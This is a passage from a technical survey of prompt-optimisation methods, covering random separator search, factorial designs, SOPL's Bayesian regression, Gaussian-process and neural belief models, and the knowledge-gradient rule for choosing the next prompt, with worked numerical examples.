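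The larger difference is that tones, unlike learning rates, have no natural order. Two nearly equal learning rates give similar results, so a few well-spaced values can represent a whole range. But results for "rude" and "technical" are little help in predicting how "humorous" will perform. This is a bigger problem for grid search, which leaves out 14 tones, than for random search, which leaves out about four.

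The argument also depends on most features being unimportant, and there is little evidence that they are. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, apply Bergstra and Bengio's reasoning to prompts and describe prompt search as a problem of low effective dimension, but they measured how quickly the accuracies of two prompts become unrelated as the texts grow less alike. On two tasks, only prompts with very similar texts had similar accuracies, while on the third the similarity extended about four times as far. These results show how smoothly accuracy changes between prompts, but accuracy that changes abruptly could depend on one feature or on all of them. Sclar and colleagues' formatting results fit the argument better, because the choice of separator mattered far more often than other aspects of the format. Nobody has published a comparison of how much each of SOPL's five features matters.

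### Random separators as a baseline

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, tested random search on separators, the short pieces of text between a question and the model's reply. People usually use "Answer:". The researchers generated alternatives in three ways: by drawing random tokens from the model's vocabulary, which produces meaningless text, by letting the model write freely with no context, and by letting it write after seeing three training examples. In each search, they tried 160 separators on 64 labelled examples and ran the best one on a test set. They did this for nine text classification tasks and eight models.

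The comparison method, OPRO, is a sequential design that shows a model its earlier separators with their scores and asks for new ones. It also had 160 attempts. The table gives average accuracy over the nine tasks for the seven models in this comparison.

| Model | "Answer:" | Best of 160 random token strings | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.5% | 62.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50.3% | 61.5% | 63.9% |
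| Mistral 7B | 69.4% | 75.5% | 76.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.0% | 75.3% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8% | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.0% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.2% | 81.9% | 80.3% |

Lu and colleagues found a difference of less than 1% between random separators and earlier self-optimisation methods such as OPRO. Across the seven models in the table, random tokens averaged 71.2%, OPRO 71.4%, and a variant of OPRO without written instructions 72.3%. Compared with the human separator, random tokens brought an average relative gain of 10%, and the headline figure for the random methods is 12%, which would raise an accuracy of 50% to 56%.

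The gain over "Answer:" exceeds 20% for the two GPT-2 models but is 2% to 4% for the three models tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations, which resemble the ones people use today. "Answer:" was also sometimes a weak baseline. GPT-2 XL scored 7.2% with it on a task with six categories, which is worse than guessing. Some of the improvement may come from getting the model to reply with a valid category.

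Random search did so well in the study partly because good separators were common. On a news classification task, a random separator beat "Answer:" about 40% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 71% depending on the model and the generator. Even at 14%, 30 draws would include a better separator about 99% of the time. However, beating one human phrase is a weak test, and random search did not always come close to the best methods. On seven tasks with a version of Llama tuned to follow instructions, random tokens averaged 73.7%, random text written by a generator that had seen training examples averaged 76.0%, and the better variant of EvoPrompt averaged 77.1%.

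The best separator for one task usually did poorly on others, so each task needed its own search. Lu and colleagues also tried grade-school maths problems with Mistral 7B. Random separators averaged 37.8%, about the same as the 38.3% for "Let's think step by step", and the best of 160 reached 47.3%. That last figure is weak evidence that some separators work better than others. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each score rests on 64 questions, and the best of 160 such scores would look impressive even if the separators were equally good.

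Lu and colleagues presented the study at a conference in June 2024 and used models released between 2019 and 2023. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026), a later audit, found a similar pattern for instructions that a model writes from random demonstrations. These instructions performed almost as well as those from more elaborate optimisers where the difficulty lay in output format or short instructions, but the elaborate optimisers still did better on some tasks that need reasoning.

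### Estimating effects with factorial designs

Because a grid includes every combination of features, its scores can be used to estimate how much each feature matters, as well as to pick the best prompt. Statisticians call such an experiment a full factorial design. For a feature with two choices, the main effect is the average score with one choice minus the average score with the other. In a grid of 32 prompts with two choices for each of five features, each average covers 16 prompts, which include every combination of the other four features once. If every validation score has an independent standard error of five points, the main effect has a standard error of 1.8 points, compared with 7.1 points for the difference between two single prompts. The same 32 scores can be used to estimate the main effects of all five features.

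A full factorial design also measures every interaction, meaning the extent to which the effect of one feature depends on the others. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) calls this wasteful, since main effects and interactions between two features are usually the most important. A fractional factorial design saves evaluations by testing a carefully chosen part of the grid. With three features that are each on or off, four prompts can replace eight:

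| Prompt | Role | Paraphrasing | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On |
| 2 | On | Off | Off |
| 3 | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | Off | Off | On |

Each feature is on in two prompts and off in two, so all three main effects can be calculated. But tone is on exactly when role and paraphrasing have the same setting. If prompts 1 and 4 score higher, the tone may have helped, or role and paraphrasing may work well only when they match. These two explanations cannot be distinguished from the four scores, a problem called confounding or aliasing. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019), which uses a design of the same size, explains that the estimates of the main effects are unbiased if the interactions between pairs are negligible.

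Larger designs have milder confounding. With five features, a 16-prompt design can confound each main effect only with the interaction of the other four. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) applied a 16-run design to five changes in how small language models are built. The largest gains mostly added up when the changes were combined, although some smaller interactions also appeared in repeated runs.

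The effects of prompt features do not always add up. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested a full grid of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency on 164 programming problems. They measured the effect of each change alone, added the effects together and compared the sum with the actual result. In the GPT-4o family, combinations of all three changes scored 3 to 12 points lower than predicted. The largest gap was for GPT-4o mini with JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency. The GPT-4.1 models showed no such pattern. Each gap is calculated from five noisy scores, so the smaller ones may be due to chance, but a gap of 12 points suggests that features chosen separately may not work well together.

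In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) tested how well such designs find a good prompt. They had 15 optional additions to a maths prompt, such as "Think through this step by step", and each prompt included exactly three. They used each design to choose 21 of the 455 possible prompts to test on Llama 3.1 8B. Balanced designs used every addition about equally often, but a random design did not. The largest standard error among the random design's estimates was 2.9 times the smallest, compared with at most 1.4 times for the three balanced designs that they had tuned with a pilot experiment.

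More even estimates did not clearly lead to better prompts. For each design, Xie and colleagues combined the three additions with the highest estimated effects and tested them on new problems. The prompt from the best balanced design scored 1.8 points higher than a prompt with no additions, and the prompt from the random design scored 1.1 points higher. The standard errors were 1.6 and 1.3 points, so neither gain is distinguishable from zero. The model already solved about 83% of the problems without additions, which left little room for improvement. Harmful additions were much easier to find. In eight of the nine designs, the three additions with the lowest estimates reduced accuracy by 4 to 7 points, mainly because of instructions to set up equations or draw a table.

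SOPL's lists are too long for a standard factorial analysis at this budget. Even without interactions, a model of its five features has 50 unknowns (a baseline and 49 differences between choices), and 30 scores cannot determine them all. The user must shorten the lists or add assumptions about how large the effects are likely to be.

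## Learning from each result with a belief model

Random search uses its scores only to pick the winner at the end, while a sequential design also uses them to predict how untested prompts will perform. To make these predictions, it needs a belief model, which gives every candidate a predicted score and an estimate of its uncertainty. SOPL's belief model is a Bayesian regression on prompt features. It can estimate more effects than it has scores because it starts with assumptions about the likely size of each effect, which it revises after every evaluation.

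### The regression in SOPL

Wang and colleagues assume that each choice in a configuration adds a fixed amount to the prompt's score. Adding these amounts directly to an accuracy could give a total above 100%, so the model uses the logit of the accuracy $u$ instead:

$$\text{logit}(u) = \ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

The logit is 0 at 50%, 0.85 at 70% and 2.2 at 90%, and it has no upper or lower limit. For a configuration with vector $x$, the model is

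$$\text{logit}(u_x) = \Theta^\top x + \epsilon$$

$\Theta$ holds one number for each of SOPL's 54 choices, and $\Theta^\top x$ adds up the numbers for the configuration's five choices. The noise $\epsilon$ covers everything else that affects the score, such as the exact instruction GPT-3.5 happened to write. It has a mean of 0 and a variance of $1/\rho$, so a high precision $\rho$ means little noise.

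Neither the effects nor the precision is known in advance, so the model describes both with probability distributions, a combination called a normal-gamma prior:

$$\Theta \sim N(\mu_\Theta,\ \Sigma_\Theta/\rho), \qquad \mu_\Theta \mid \rho \sim N(\theta,\ \Sigma/\rho), \qquad \rho \sim \text{Gamma}(a, b)$$

The vector $\mu_\Theta$ contains the average effects, and $\theta$ is the current estimate of them. The diagonal of the matrix $\Sigma$ shows how uncertain each estimate is, and the other entries show how the errors in different estimates are related. $\Sigma_\Theta$ allows the effects to vary around their averages from one evaluation to the next. The numbers $a$ and $b$ describe the belief about the noise, and $a/b$ is the estimated precision.

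Suppose evaluation $n$ tests configuration $x_n$ and finds accuracy $u_n$. The update is easier to read with names for two quantities:

$$r_n = \text{logit}(u_n) - \theta_n^\top x_n, \qquad d_n = 1 + x_n^\top(\Sigma_n + \Sigma_\Theta)\,x_n$$

The first is the gap between the result and the prediction. The second is the variance that the model expected this gap to have, relative to the variance of the noise. Let $g_n = \Sigma_n x_n / d_n$, a vector that sets how far each estimate moves for a given gap. The new beliefs are

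$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + r_n\, g_n, \qquad \Sigma_{n+1} = \Sigma_n - d_n\, g_n g_n^\top$$

$$a_{n+1} = a_n + \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad b_{n+1} = b_n + \frac{r_n^2}{2 d_n}$$

The first equation moves the estimated effects towards the result, with larger changes for the effects that are more uncertain. The second reduces that uncertainty. The last two revise the noise estimate. Results far from their predictions increase $b$, which lowers the estimated precision.

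### A worked update

For example, a search might have only two features: a tone that is clear or rude, and paraphrasing that is off or on. The vector lists the choices in the order clear, rude, off, on. All four effects start at 0, so every prompt has a predicted accuracy of 50%. $\Sigma$ starts as the identity matrix, so the effects are unrelated and equally uncertain. $\Sigma_\Theta$ is 0.

The program tests the clear prompt without paraphrasing, $x = (1,0,1,0)$, and 70% of the answers are correct. The logit of 0.7 is 0.847 and the prediction was 0, so $r = 0.847$. The prompt contains two choices, so $d = 1 + 2 = 3$. The estimates for "clear" and "off" both rise by $0.847/3 = 0.282$, and the other two stay at 0.

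Next, the program tests the clear prompt with paraphrasing and gets 40%. The table shows the predicted accuracy of all four prompts at each stage.

| Prompt | At the start | After "clear, off" scores 70% | After "clear, on" scores 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, off | 50% | 64% | 62% |
| Clear, on | 50% | 57% | 46% |
| Rude, off | 50% | 57% | 59% |
| Rude, on | 50% | 50% | 44% |

The prediction for the tested prompt rises to 64% instead of 70% because the model treats part of the result as noise. The predictions for untested prompts that share one choice with it rise to 57%, while the prediction for the prompt that shares no choices with it stays at 50%.

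The result of 40% also raises the estimate for "off" from 0.282 to 0.368, although the prompt that produced it had paraphrasing on. The first test gave evidence only about the sum of "clear" and "off", so their covariance in the model became $-1/3$, which means that if one contributes less, the other probably contributes more. The low score suggests that "clear" contributes less than previously estimated. The prediction for the rude prompt without paraphrasing therefore increases again, to 59%, although the program has never tested a rude prompt.

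The model also gives a variance for each prediction, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Before any tests, this variance is 2 times the noise variance for every prompt. The first test lowers it to 0.67 times for the tested prompt and 1.67 times for the prompts that share one choice with it, but leaves it unchanged for the remaining prompt. Rules for choosing the next prompt can use these variances as well as the predictions.

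### How much the prior matters

When there are more unknowns than scores, many different sets of effects fit the scores exactly, and the prior determines which of them is most probable under the model. The example uses an identity matrix for $\Sigma$, which amounts to assuming that a typical effect is about as large as the noise. With a prior variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the result of 70% would raise the prediction for a prompt that shares one choice to only 52%. With a variance of 10, the prediction would rise to 60%. Wang and colleagues do not give their starting values in the paper, but they have published their code.

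A prior mean of 0 can also mislead the search. On a hard task where most prompts score about 20%, the model would predict 50% for a prompt that shares no choices with those already tested, so untested choices would look better than they are. A user could correct this by testing a few random prompts first and setting the prior mean to match their average score.

Wang and colleagues point out that the prior can include existing knowledge. A user who expects "stern" and "rude" to have similar effects could give them a positive covariance. With a covariance of 0.5, a result of 70% for a rude prompt in the example would raise the estimate for "stern" by 0.141, half the increase for "rude". With no covariance, the estimate for a tone stays the same until the program tries that tone.

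### Interactions between features

The regression adds the effects together, so it assumes that a tone has the same effect on the logit whatever the other choices are. Wang and colleagues write that their approach can capture interactions, but none of the 54 variables they describe represents one. To capture an interaction, the user would have to add a variable that is 1 only when two particular choices occur together. Covering every pair of choices from different features would take 1,027 more variables. Covering only the pairs of tone and paraphrasing choices would take 38, which is still more than the number of evaluations.

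With so few scores, leaving out interactions can improve predictions even when some exist. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five optional parts of an AI agent, such as tools, a planning instruction and a step in which the model reviews its own work. The agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B and answered questions that required combining several facts. An additive regression explained 87% of the variation in scores when it predicted each combination's score from the other 31. A regression with all ten pairwise interactions fitted the 32 scores more closely but explained only 75% in the same test.

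Much of the additive model's success came from the effect of tools. The average score was 0.204 with tools and 0.043 without them, so a model that included only tools would have predicted many of the differences. The average effects were less reliable for finer choices. The self-review step made almost no difference on average, but adding it to an agent that had only tools lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten runs. Liu also cites a study by Lauziere and colleagues in which a regression with pairwise interactions explained 72% to 77% of the variation between prompts for arithmetic tasks.

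Whether effects add up also depends on the scale. Suppose a prompt has 90% accuracy, and each of two changes lowers the logit of that accuracy by 1. Each change alone reduces accuracy to 77%, a loss of 13 points, and together they reduce it to 55%, a loss of 35. The effects add up exactly in logits, but in percentage points the combined loss is 9 points larger than the sum of the separate losses. Jadhav and colleagues measured interactions as the actual score minus the sum of the baseline and the separate effects, so part of the shortfall they found in combined prompts may come from the scale.

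### Noise and extreme scores

SOPL assumes that the noise has the same variance on the logit scale for every prompt. However, the error from scoring a prompt with true accuracy $p$ on $V$ questions has a standard deviation of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{V\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

With 100 questions, the standard error of the log-odds of accuracy is about 0.20 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.46 at 95%. The model assumes the same noise at every score, so it gives very high and very low scores too much weight.

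The problem is worst at the extremes. Scores of 0% and 100% have infinite logits, so SOPL replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. With 100 questions, these are the only scores the rule changes. In the two-feature example, a first score of 0% would have reduced the prediction for a prompt sharing one choice from 50% to 9%, while a single correct answer would have reduced it to 18%. Going from 50 to 51 correct answers changes that prediction by only 0.3 points. This sensitivity could affect SOPL's hardest task, judging how similar two sentences are, where even the prompts it selected averaged only 6% on the test.

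A regression that used the number of correct answers directly would weight each score appropriately and not need clipping, but its updates would no longer have simple formulas. Schneider and colleagues also assume constant noise, "for analytical convenience". Their model predicts error rates instead of logits, so extreme scores have less influence.

### Gaussian processes on text embeddings

SOPL can learn only about the features on its list. A belief model that takes the text of a prompt as its input does not need such a list. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which predicts a prompt's score from the scores of similar prompts. A function called a kernel measures the similarity of any two prompts. Let $v$ be the list of observed scores, shifted so that their average is 0, and let $K$ contain the similarities between the tested prompts. For a new prompt, let $k_*$ contain its similarities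 to the tested ones and $k_{**}$ its similarity to itself. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the prediction and its variance are

$$k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} v \qquad \text{and} \qquad k_{**} - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

With a fixed noise level, SOPL's regression is a special case. If the prior covariance is the identity matrix, the similarity of two prompts is the number of choices they share. In the worked example, the tested prompt has a similarity of 2 with itself and 1 with a prompt that shares one of its choices. With a noise variance of 1, the predicted logit for the second prompt is $1 \times 0.847/(2+1) = 0.282$, as before.

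For free text, the kernel usually gives prompts a high similarity when their embeddings are close. Schneider and colleagues use 768-number embeddings from BERT, a language model released in 2018. Two dozen scores are too few to learn which of the 768 numbers affect accuracy. Standard methods for shortening embeddings keep the directions in which the texts differ most, which may be unrelated to accuracy. Two instructions can also have similar meanings but very different scores.

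Schneider and colleagues address this with a deep kernel, in which neural networks convert the embeddings into a shorter description before the Gaussian process compares them. One network processes the instruction, another processes the demonstrations, and a third combines their outputs into ten numbers. Training adjusts the networks and the kernel together to make the observed scores as probable as possible. Separate networks help because a search often reuses an instruction with different demonstrations, and a single embedding of the whole prompt can hide the shared instruction.

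To check what the networks learn, Schneider and colleagues trained them on the scores of 200 prompts for maths problems and applied them to 50 others. Among the new prompts, those with similar accuracies were close together in the ten-number description, while the original embeddings showed no clear pattern. This test had far more data than a typical search, whose budget was only 25 full evaluations. The method starts training as soon as it has four scores from the same number of questions, which is very little for networks with thousands of adjustable weights. Even so, with the same rule for choosing prompts, the deep kernel reduced the final validation error by 38% compared with an ordinary Gaussian process on embeddings. Using separate networks for instructions and demonstrations reduced it by a further 13%. (Both figures use a scale on which the best available prompt has an error of 0.)

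A language model can also define the features, as in ReElicit, a method from Meta that Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) describe in *Embedding by Elicitation*.

1. A language model reads the prompts tested so far with their scores and proposes a few features that might explain the differences, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer format.
2. Without seeing the scores, the model rates every prompt on each feature from 0 to 1.
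3. The program repeats this to obtain several sets of features and keeps the one that best predicts scores left out of the fit. The set from the previous round also competes.
4. A Gaussian process learns from the ratings and selects a promising combination, and the language model writes a prompt to match it.

The Gaussian process learned from 5 to 25 scores, and it predicted left-out scores better than their average did. This is encouraging for feature-based models in general, but the test somewhat favored the model. The language model had been given all the scores, including the left-out ones, when it proposed the features, and the program had chosen the features because they did well in the same kind of test.

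### Choices as labels in MIPROv2

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, developed MIPRO for programs that call a language model several times, with a different prompt for each step. It first generates a list of instructions and a list of demonstration sets for every step, then searches for the best combination. Its belief model, and that of its successor MIPROv2, is a tree-structured Parzen estimator. Instead of predicting a score, this estimator divides the tested combinations into a good group and the rest, and compares how often each choice appears in the two groups:

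$$\frac{\text{frequency among the good combinations}}{\text{frequency among the rest}}$$

Suppose the program has tested 20 combinations and counts the best five as good. If instruction 3 appears in three of those five and in three of the other 15, the ratio is $0.6/0.2 = 3$, so the search will favour it. In practice, the estimator smooths these frequencies so that untested choices can still be selected. MIPRO uses a version that models choices jointly, so it can capture that an instruction works well with a particular set of demonstrations, which SOPL's additive regression cannot do.

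The estimator receives only the position of each instruction in the list, not its text. Schneider and colleagues argue that this wastes information, since two almost identical instructions look as different to the estimator as any other pair. The same objection applies to SOPL's tones unless the prior links them. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues note that the estimator can only choose from the existing lists and cannot use what it learns to write better instructions.

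### Neural networks in EASE and INSTINCT

*Prompt Optimization with EASE?* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to choose demonstrations. An embedding model converts an ordered list of five demonstrations into numbers, and the network learns to predict the validation score from them. After each evaluation, the program retrains the network on all the scores so far. It also calculates the uncertainty of each prediction, so the search can try promising lists whose scores are still uncertain. Changing the order changes the embedding, so EASE can learn about order as well as content. SOPL cannot do this because it treats each ordered set as a separate label.

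Predicting a score for every possible list would be impractical, because 100 examples and five positions give 10 billion lists if examples can repeat. EASE therefore draws a large random sample of lists in each round and predicts scores only for those whose examples most resemble the validation questions. This saves computation, but it can exclude a good list whose examples are less similar to those questions.

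*Use Your INSTINCT* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes INSTINCT, a method for searching over instructions that builds on InstructZero. InstructZero varies a soft prompt, a string of numbers that replaces words in an open model's input. The open model then writes an instruction for the black-box model that answers the questions. InstructZero uses a Gaussian process to predict scores from the soft prompts. However, soft prompts that are far apart can produce the same instruction, and therefore the same score, so the distance between them is a poor measure of similarity.

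INSTINCT instead uses the open model's internal representation of the soft prompt, taken just before the model starts to write. A small neural network predicts the score from this representation. In tests, soft prompts that led to the same instruction had much closer representations than those that led to different ones. Using the representation helped most in the early rounds, when there were few scores to learn from. The method needs access to the internals of the model that writes the instructions, but not to those of the model that answers the questions.

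| Belief model | Input | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SOPL's regression | Listed features | Misses interactions and anything not on the list |
| Ordinary Gaussian process | Embedding of the whole prompt | Too many dimensions for a few dozen scores |
| Deep kernel | Separate embeddings of the instruction and demonstrations | Must train neural networks on very few scores |
| ReElicit | Ratings on features that a language model proposes | Depends on that model's choice of features and its ratings |
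| MIPROv2 | Positions in lists of instructions and demonstrations | Ignores the content of the text |
| EASE | Embedding of an ordered list of demonstrations | Needs many scores and considers only a sample of the lists |
| INSTINCT | Internal representation from an open model | Needs many scores and a second model |

The experiments with EASE and INSTINCT allowed 165 evaluations per search, more than five times SOPL's budget. INSTINCT's first 40 evaluations were random draws that gave its network initial training data, so a search limited to 30 evaluations would end before that stage was complete.

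## Choosing the next prompt with the knowledge gradient and its rivals

A sequential search needs a rule that uses the belief model's predictions and uncertainties to choose the next prompt to evaluate. In SOPL, the user can change this rule without changing the regression. Wang and colleagues used the same regression to compare greedy choice, Thompson sampling and the knowledge gradient (KG). They did not test expected improvement, which is closely related to KG and common in other searches that use a belief model.

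### Four rules for the next evaluation

Greedy choice evaluates the configuration with the highest predicted score. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of allowed configurations and $\theta_n$ holds the estimated effects after the results so far, it picks

$$x_n = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \ \theta_n^\top x$$

Greedy choice doesn't account for uncertainty, so the search can get stuck. With the prior from the earlier worked update, where every effect starts at 0, a first score of 70% raises the estimates for all five choices in the tested configuration above those of their alternatives. Greedy choice then picks the same configuration again, and keeps picking it as long as those estimates stay above 0. GPT-3.5 may write a different instruction each time, but these tests provide no information about the other tones or demonstrations. On a hard task, a first score of 20% lowers the five estimates,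 so greedy choice moves to untested choices.

Thompson sampling, which FormatSpread used with a separate draw for each format, adds randomness in proportion to the uncertainty. SOPL draws a noise level and then a full set of 54 effects from its beliefs:

$$\hat\rho \sim \text{Gamma}(a_n, b_n), \qquad \hat\theta \sim N(\theta_n,\ \Sigma_n/\hat\rho)$$

It then evaluates the configuration that is best under $\hat\theta$. If the prior treats all choices alike, the first configuration is a random draw from the whole space, as in random search. Later draws favour choices that have done well.

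Expected improvement measures how far a prompt's true score might exceed the best score so far. Searches with noisy scores often use the highest predicted score, $p^*$, as the reference. If $f_x$ is the unknown true score of prompt $x$, the rule evaluates the prompt with the largest value of

$$\text{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ f_x - p^*)\right]$$

A prompt can have a high value because its predicted score is high or because that prediction is very uncertain. The formula leaves out noise, as if each evaluation gave the prompt's true score.

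KG also favors prompts with uncertain scores, but only when a result could change which prompt the search would choose. It evaluates the prompt whose result is expected to most increase the highest predicted score.

A choice between three prompts shows how the rules differ. The predictions below are on the logit scale, and the beliefs about the prompts are independent. Each evaluation has noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, roughly the sampling error from 26 questions.

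| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation of the belief | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy within one standard deviation | 60% to 65% | 45% to 73% | 38% to 67% |
| Chance that Thompson sampling picks it | 42% | 39% | 19% |
| Expected improvement | 0.040 | 0.193 | 0.091 |
| Knowledge gradient | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.060 |

Greedy choice evaluates A because it has the highest prediction. KG and expected improvement both select B, which is almost as good on current evidence and could be much better. Thompson sampling is most likely to evaluate A, although another result for A would almost certainly leave the choice unchanged. Bandit methods were designed for a gambler who keeps the winnings from every pull, and favouring A suits that gambler. A prompt search benefits from a good intermediate score only if the score affects which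 prompt is returned at the end.

### Deriving the knowledge gradient

If the search stopped now, the best choice under its beliefs would be the configuration with the highest predicted score. The value of the current beliefs $S_n$ is therefore

$$V(S_n) = \max_{y \in \mathcal{X}} \ \theta_n^\top y$$

One more evaluation changes the beliefs to $S_{n+1}$ and may make a different configuration the best choice. The KG value of configuration $x$ is the expected rise in this maximum:

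$$\nu_x = \mathbb{E}\left[\,V(S_{n+1}) \mid S_n,\ x\,\right] - V(S_n)$$

The value is never negative. Under the model, a new result leaves each prediction unchanged on average, because possible increases and decreases cancel out. The gain comes from being able to switch after seeing the result. The search can choose B if its new result is good and keep A if it is bad.

For independent beliefs with a known noise level, the calculation takes three steps. Suppose that the belief about a prompt has standard deviation $\sigma$ and that the noise has standard deviation $\lambda$. Before the evaluation, the change in the prediction has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

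$$\tilde\sigma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}}$$

For B, this is $0.36/\sqrt{0.36 + 0.16} = 0.499$. It is smaller than the original uncertainty of 0.6 because a noisy result cannot remove all of that uncertainty.

The next step is to find the gap $\Delta$ between the prompt's prediction and the highest prediction among the others. B is 0.1 below A, so its prediction must rise by more than 0.1 to change the choice. Finally, averaging over all possible results gives

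$$\nu = \tilde\sigma\left[\varphi(z) + z\,\Phi(z)\right], \qquad z = -\frac{\Delta}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative probability. For B, $z = -0.200$ and the KG value is 0.153. Near A's accuracy, a gain of that size is worth about 3.5 percentage points.

B will overtake A if its validation score is above about 63%, which has a probability of 42%. If B overtakes A, the best prediction rises by 0.36 on average. C would need a score above about 66% to overtake A, which has a probability of 21%. A would lose its lead only if its own prediction fell by 0.1, but the standard deviation of that prediction's change is only 0.024, so A's KG value is about one ten-millionth.

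For B and C, expected improvement uses the same formula with $\sigma$ in place of $\tilde\sigma$, so it agrees with the knowledge gradient when there is no noise. The two rules differ on A, the leader. Expected improvement gives A a value of 0.040 because A's true score may be higher than predicted, even though confirming this would not lead to a better choice.

### One result for many prompts

With independent beliefs, an evaluation can change only the prediction for the prompt it tests. When beliefs are correlated, a result for $x$ also changes the prediction for any related prompt $y$. For a known noise level, the standard deviation of that change is the size of

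$$\frac{\text{Cov}(x, y)}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \lambda^2}}$$

A negative covariance means that a good result for $x$ lowers the prediction for $y$.

If the beliefs about B and C in the example have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the two prompts share a template and a tone, the KG value of C rises from 0.060 to 0.114. Almost all of this value comes from the information C's score would give about B. An excellent score for C raises both predictions, but B starts so far ahead that it nearly always stays above C. KG can therefore lead to testing one prompt because of the information its score would give about another.

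The two-feature example from the previous section shows how this works in a regression. The clear prompt without paraphrasing had just scored 70%, and the program could test any of four prompts next. With a known noise variance of 1, their KG values are:

| Next prompt to test | Choices changed since the first test | KG value |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, paraphrasing off | None | 0.036 |
| Clear, paraphrasing on | Paraphrasing | 0.263 |
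| Rude, paraphrasing off | Tone | 0.263 |
| Rude, paraphrasing on | Both | 0.232 |

A greedy choice would repeat the first test, which has the lowest KG value. KG would change one choice and keep the other, because the first test's good score could have come from either "clear" or "off". If the clear prompt also does well with paraphrasing on, the estimate for "on" rises and the estimate for "off" falls, so the difference between them changes quickly. Testing the rude prompt with paraphrasing on would leave the estimates for "clear" and "off" unchanged.

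In SOPL's full space, each configuration shares at least one choice with 19,151 others, or 70% of the space. If the effects start out unrelated, the first evaluation changes the predictions for all of these. Many of the changes are small and based on weak evidence, such as a shared paraphrasing setting. A result that moved every prediction by the same amount would have a KG value of 0, because it would leave their ranking unchanged.

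### From selecting populations to selecting prompts

The rule comes from ranking and selection, the statistical problem of finding the best of several alternatives from noisy samples. Gupta and Miescke studied it in *Bayesian look ahead one-stage sampling allocations for selection of the best population* (1996). They considered independent normal populations with unknown means and a common, known variance, as in the three-prompt example. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2018) trace KG to that paper and to Frazier, Powell and Dayanik (2008), and credit expected improvement to Jones and colleagues (1998).

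The names of these policies overlap in the literature. In *Sequential sampling to myopically maximize the expected value of information* (2010), Chick, Branke and Schmidt also derived a rule that chooses one sample at a time by the expected value of its information. Wang and colleagues call this policy expected improvement and treat that term as another name for KG.

In 2009, Frazier, Powell and Dayanik extended KG to correlated normal beliefs, so that a sample from one alternative could inform the choice among others. Their method still had to go through every alternative, which becomes slow when alternatives are combinations of features, because each added feature increases the number of combinations.

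Han, Ryzhov and Defourny (2016), in *Optimal Learning in Linear Regression With Combinatorial Feature Selection*, replaced the list with a regression on features and allowed the noise level to be unknown. Their motivation was to learn effective nonprofit fundraising strategies from a limited number of attempts. Moazeni, Defourny and Wilczak (2020), in *Sequential Learning in Designing Marketing Campaigns for Market Entry*, applied a similar method to insurance advertising, using features that described both the advertisement and its target customers.

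Moazeni also developed SOPL with two other researchers. It reuses much of this mathematics, replacing the advertising campaign with a prompt configuration and the campaign's response with the configuration's validation score.

### How SOPL computes the values

The noise level was known in the examples above, but SOPL has to estimate it. This uncertainty makes extreme results more likely than under a normal distribution, so the possible results follow a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. It has $2a_n$ degrees of freedom, which set how heavy the tails are. Each evaluation adds ½ to $a_n$, and therefore one degree of freedom, which brings the distribution closer to normal.

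Let $T$ be a random variable with this distribution. The KG value of configuration $x$ is then

$$\nu_x = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{y \in \mathcal{X}} \left(p_y + q_y(x)\,T\right)\right] - \max_{y \in \mathcal{X}} p_y$$

$$p_y = \theta_n^\top y, \qquad q_y(x) = \sqrt{\frac{b_n}{a_n\, d(x)}}\ x^\top \Sigma_n\, y, \qquad d(x) = 1 + x^\top(\Sigma_n + \Sigma_\Theta)\,x$$

Here $p_y$ is the current prediction for configuration $y$, and $q_y(x)$ is how much that prediction changes per unit of $T$. Each configuration's updated prediction is a straight line in $T$ that equals $p_y$ at $T = 0$. If $T$ were known, the search would choose the configuration whose line is highest at that value.

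For a list of alternatives, Frazier and colleagues' 2009 method sorts the lines by slope and finds the points where the highest line changes. Let the lines that are highest somewhere have slopes $q_1 < q_2 < \dots$, and let $c_k$ be the value of $T$ where line $k+1$ overtakes line $k$. The KG value is

$$\nu_x = \sum_k (q_{k+1} - q_k)\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\ T - |c_k|)\right]$$

Moazeni and colleagues give the formula for each expectation under the t distribution, so this calculation is exact. Applying it directly to SOPL would require comparing 27,360 lines for each of 27,360 candidate tests, or about 749 million lines per decision. Warren Powell's guide *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient* suggests keeping a separate belief for each alternative only when there are fewer than about 1,000.

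SOPL replaces the t distribution with a few representative values $t_1, \dots, t_J$, each with a weight $w_j$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{y} \left(p_y + q_y(x)\,T\right)\right] \approx \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j \max_{y} \left(p_y + q_y(x)\,t_j\right)$$

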